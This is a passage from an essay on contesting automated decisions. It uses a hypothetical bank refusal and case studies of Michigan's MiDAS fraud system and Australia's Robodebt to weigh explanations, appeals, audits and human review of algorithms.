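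Audits also cover only what somebody chooses to test. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) writes that sellers of hiring software advertise bias audits, but that as far as he knows none has let outsiders audit whether its tools predict job performance. He cites journalists who found that Retorio, a tool that assesses videos of candidates, scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A bias audit might well miss this, but a candidate who learned that her score depended on the background of her video would see the problem at once.

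### Correcting the file

A right to see and correct their data lets people fix errors that a general test misses. The best-known figures on errors in credit files come from the US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012). The researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three big credit bureaus. About 26 percent found at least one error that might affect their score, and 21 percent got a bureau to change at least one report. Thirteen percent saw their score change, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category.

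About four in five of the people who disputed something in their credit reports got at least part of it changed, but they had expert help, and the figures are more than a decade old. A change also doesn't prove that the entry was wrong, because a credit bureau must delete an entry it can't verify. In a follow-up published in 2015, 84 of 121 people with unresolved disputes still believed that some of the information was false.

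Correcting errors wouldn't help Ruth, because the record of her three missed payments is accurate. She objects to what the bank infers from them, which she can't contest on a dispute form. Even someone whose file does contain an error benefits from reasons, because she can first check the entries that lowered her score.

### Michigan's fraud findings

An appeal can address inferences as well as data, if people manage to file one. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties, often without any employee involved.

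A common mistake was to average people's wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaged over the 13 weeks, that total is $500 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout and lied about it.

The agency later reviewed the cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The last column is calculated from its percentages.

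| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

An earlier review had found an even higher error rate, 93 percent, among the computer's findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state began refunding more than $20.8 million.

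Some of these people had received money they weren't entitled to. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says this was true of most reversals, but that the people hadn't intended to commit fraud. A wage record can show that somebody was overpaid, but not whether she lied or misunderstood a form.

People could appeal all along, and those who did had a reasonable chance of success. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 percent of all the agency decisions they reviewed. But appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 percent of the total. A state audit found that the backlog of all appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

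People probably filed few appeals partly because they didn't know what the agency had accused them of, or that it had accused them at all. A class-action lawsuit alleged that the agency sent its questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, so they never answered. In April 2016, state auditors said the agency needed to explain better why it accused people of fraud, according to FOX 17. A claimant who has to prove that she wasn't working in a particular week first needs to know which week is in question, so for her an appeal can't replace an explanation.

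A claimant would need less explanation if the agency had to prove its case, which is roughly what happened in the later review. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), federal officials had disallowed averaging wages, so reviewers reversed fraud findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Claimants could benefit from this without understanding the averaging.

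### A rule that anyone could follow

Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, averaged yearly earnings from tax records in much the same way. If the average for a fortnight was higher than what a person had reported, officials asked her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or they found her answer unsatisfactory, they assumed she owed money and added a 10 percent "recovery fee".

The Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department had matched tax data before Robodebt. A compliance officer then looked at the most suspicious files and often asked the person and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed most of that work and left the person to disprove the debt.

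A decision can be explained completely and accurately and still have no justification. The department could have told each person, "Your employers paid you 26,000 dollars last year. We divided that by 26 and assumed that you earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight." The arithmetic would have been easy to check, but the debt would still have been unlawful because, with very rare exceptions, the law required officials to use what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

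The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two kinds of arbitrary decision. Decision-makers may apply their rules inconsistently, or they may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A plain published rule, such as the bank's rule about three missed payments, would protect people against inconsistency, but not against an unjustified rule applied consistently, as Robodebt's averaging was.

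A federal judge, Bernard Murphy, later found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars in debts against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*.

### Why the other checks didn't stop it

Australia's Robodebt scheme had nearly all the safeguards that Ruth's bank is offering. People could correct their income figures and appeal to an independent tribunal, and an ombudsman investigated the whole scheme.

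The tribunal often got the law right. Between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, according to Kyrou. But it didn't publish these decisions. The department didn't appeal against any of the adverse ones and kept averaging everyone else's income, arguing that some tribunal members accepted the method. An internal recommendation from May 2018 contained a warning that an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

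So the appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the rule. They also reached very few people. Even 431 decisions is about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, and the University of Sydney (2023) estimates that 5 in 10,000 obtained access to justice.

The ombudsman's investigation should have made up for this, since it looked at the scheme as a whole. In April 2017 he concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law, although the department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during the investigation, but said there wasn't enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. An auditor who depends on the organisation under audit for the crucial documents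 can end up clearing it, and the organisation can then use that conclusion against its critics.

The rule's simplicity helped critics, who were publicly attacking the averaging by the end of 2016. They could hardly have done so that soon if a secret neural network had produced the debts. But the department kept using averaging until late 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser had said that parts of the process broke the law.

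The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several protections together. It wanted departments to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear path to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions, and wanted the new tribunal to publish its important welfare rulings. Under the bill that Kyrou describes, the tribunal's president must also tell ministers about systemic problems, so that 431 similar rulings can't go unread.

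### A human in the way

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) criticizes the sort of reassurance the bank might offer by saying that Paul reviews every refusal. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, since they follow bad advice and override good advice. The policies also let an agency defend a dubious tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when the tool fails.

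Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the system.

Michigan's figures give him some support. Investigators had handled 22,589 of the reviewed cases, and 44 percent of those findings were reversed. That is much better than 85 percent, though the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Partway through the review, the agency reported that averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in cases involving staff. A person who applies the same faulty method to the same records will tend to repeat the computer's mistake.

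Human review can work if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority. National Law Review warns that routine approval is unlikely to satisfy European law. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had other information about the families and often noticed when a faulty score was too low. Narayanan cites a study in which 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked.

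In the Michigan review, human reviewers reversed about 44,000 findings. They could no longer rely on averages, and in 15 percent of the reversals in that interim count, they had contacted the claimant and learned something new. But they did this more than a year after the original decisions, and probably more than three years after for some claimants.

I think the reply is right, but it leaves much of Green's argument intact. Ten percent of judges is not many, and an organisation that buys software to save staff time has a reason to limit the time reviewers spend on each case. Green can accept that review sometimes works and still insist that the bank show that Paul's review works. The bank can't show this from the fact that he approves most refusals, because he would do that if the decisions were good and he reviewed them carefully, but also if he never opened the file.

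### The organisation around the score

Narayanan argues more broadly that the harm a scoring system does depends more on the organisation using it than on the algorithm's statistical properties. He gives the example of Kentucky, where risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, release increased similarly for both groups. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones, a difference that an audit of the formula alone would have missed.

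He is less convincing about systems with nobody between the output and the penalty. When a computer makes 40,195 findings of fraud and 85 percent of them don't hold up, we can learn most of what we need from its error rate. Even in Kentucky, researchers found the disparity by counting, though they counted the judges' decisions as well as the scores. His argument works better as advice to test the whole process, including the letters, the deadlines and the reviewers.

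Narayanan observes that appeals and explanations need staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. He describes a pattern in which companies sell full automation and then, once errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. He suggests counting the cost of human involvement when choosing a model. Suppose a more opaque model would save Ruth's bank 20,000 euros a year in defaults but add an hour to each of 500 appeals. At 50 euros an hour, the extra work would cost 25,000 euros, so the bank would be better off with the simpler model.

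Counting this cost also weakens the bank's case for withholding reasons. The manager who hears Ruth's appeal needs to know which entries lowered her score to tell whether her hospital stay matters. Once the bank has prepared that list for him, it can send Ruth a copy at little extra cost. The bank should also record why appeals succeed. If 30 of this year's 40 successful appeals concern payments missed through illness, it should change how it treats those payments, because other people with the same problem may not know they can appeal.
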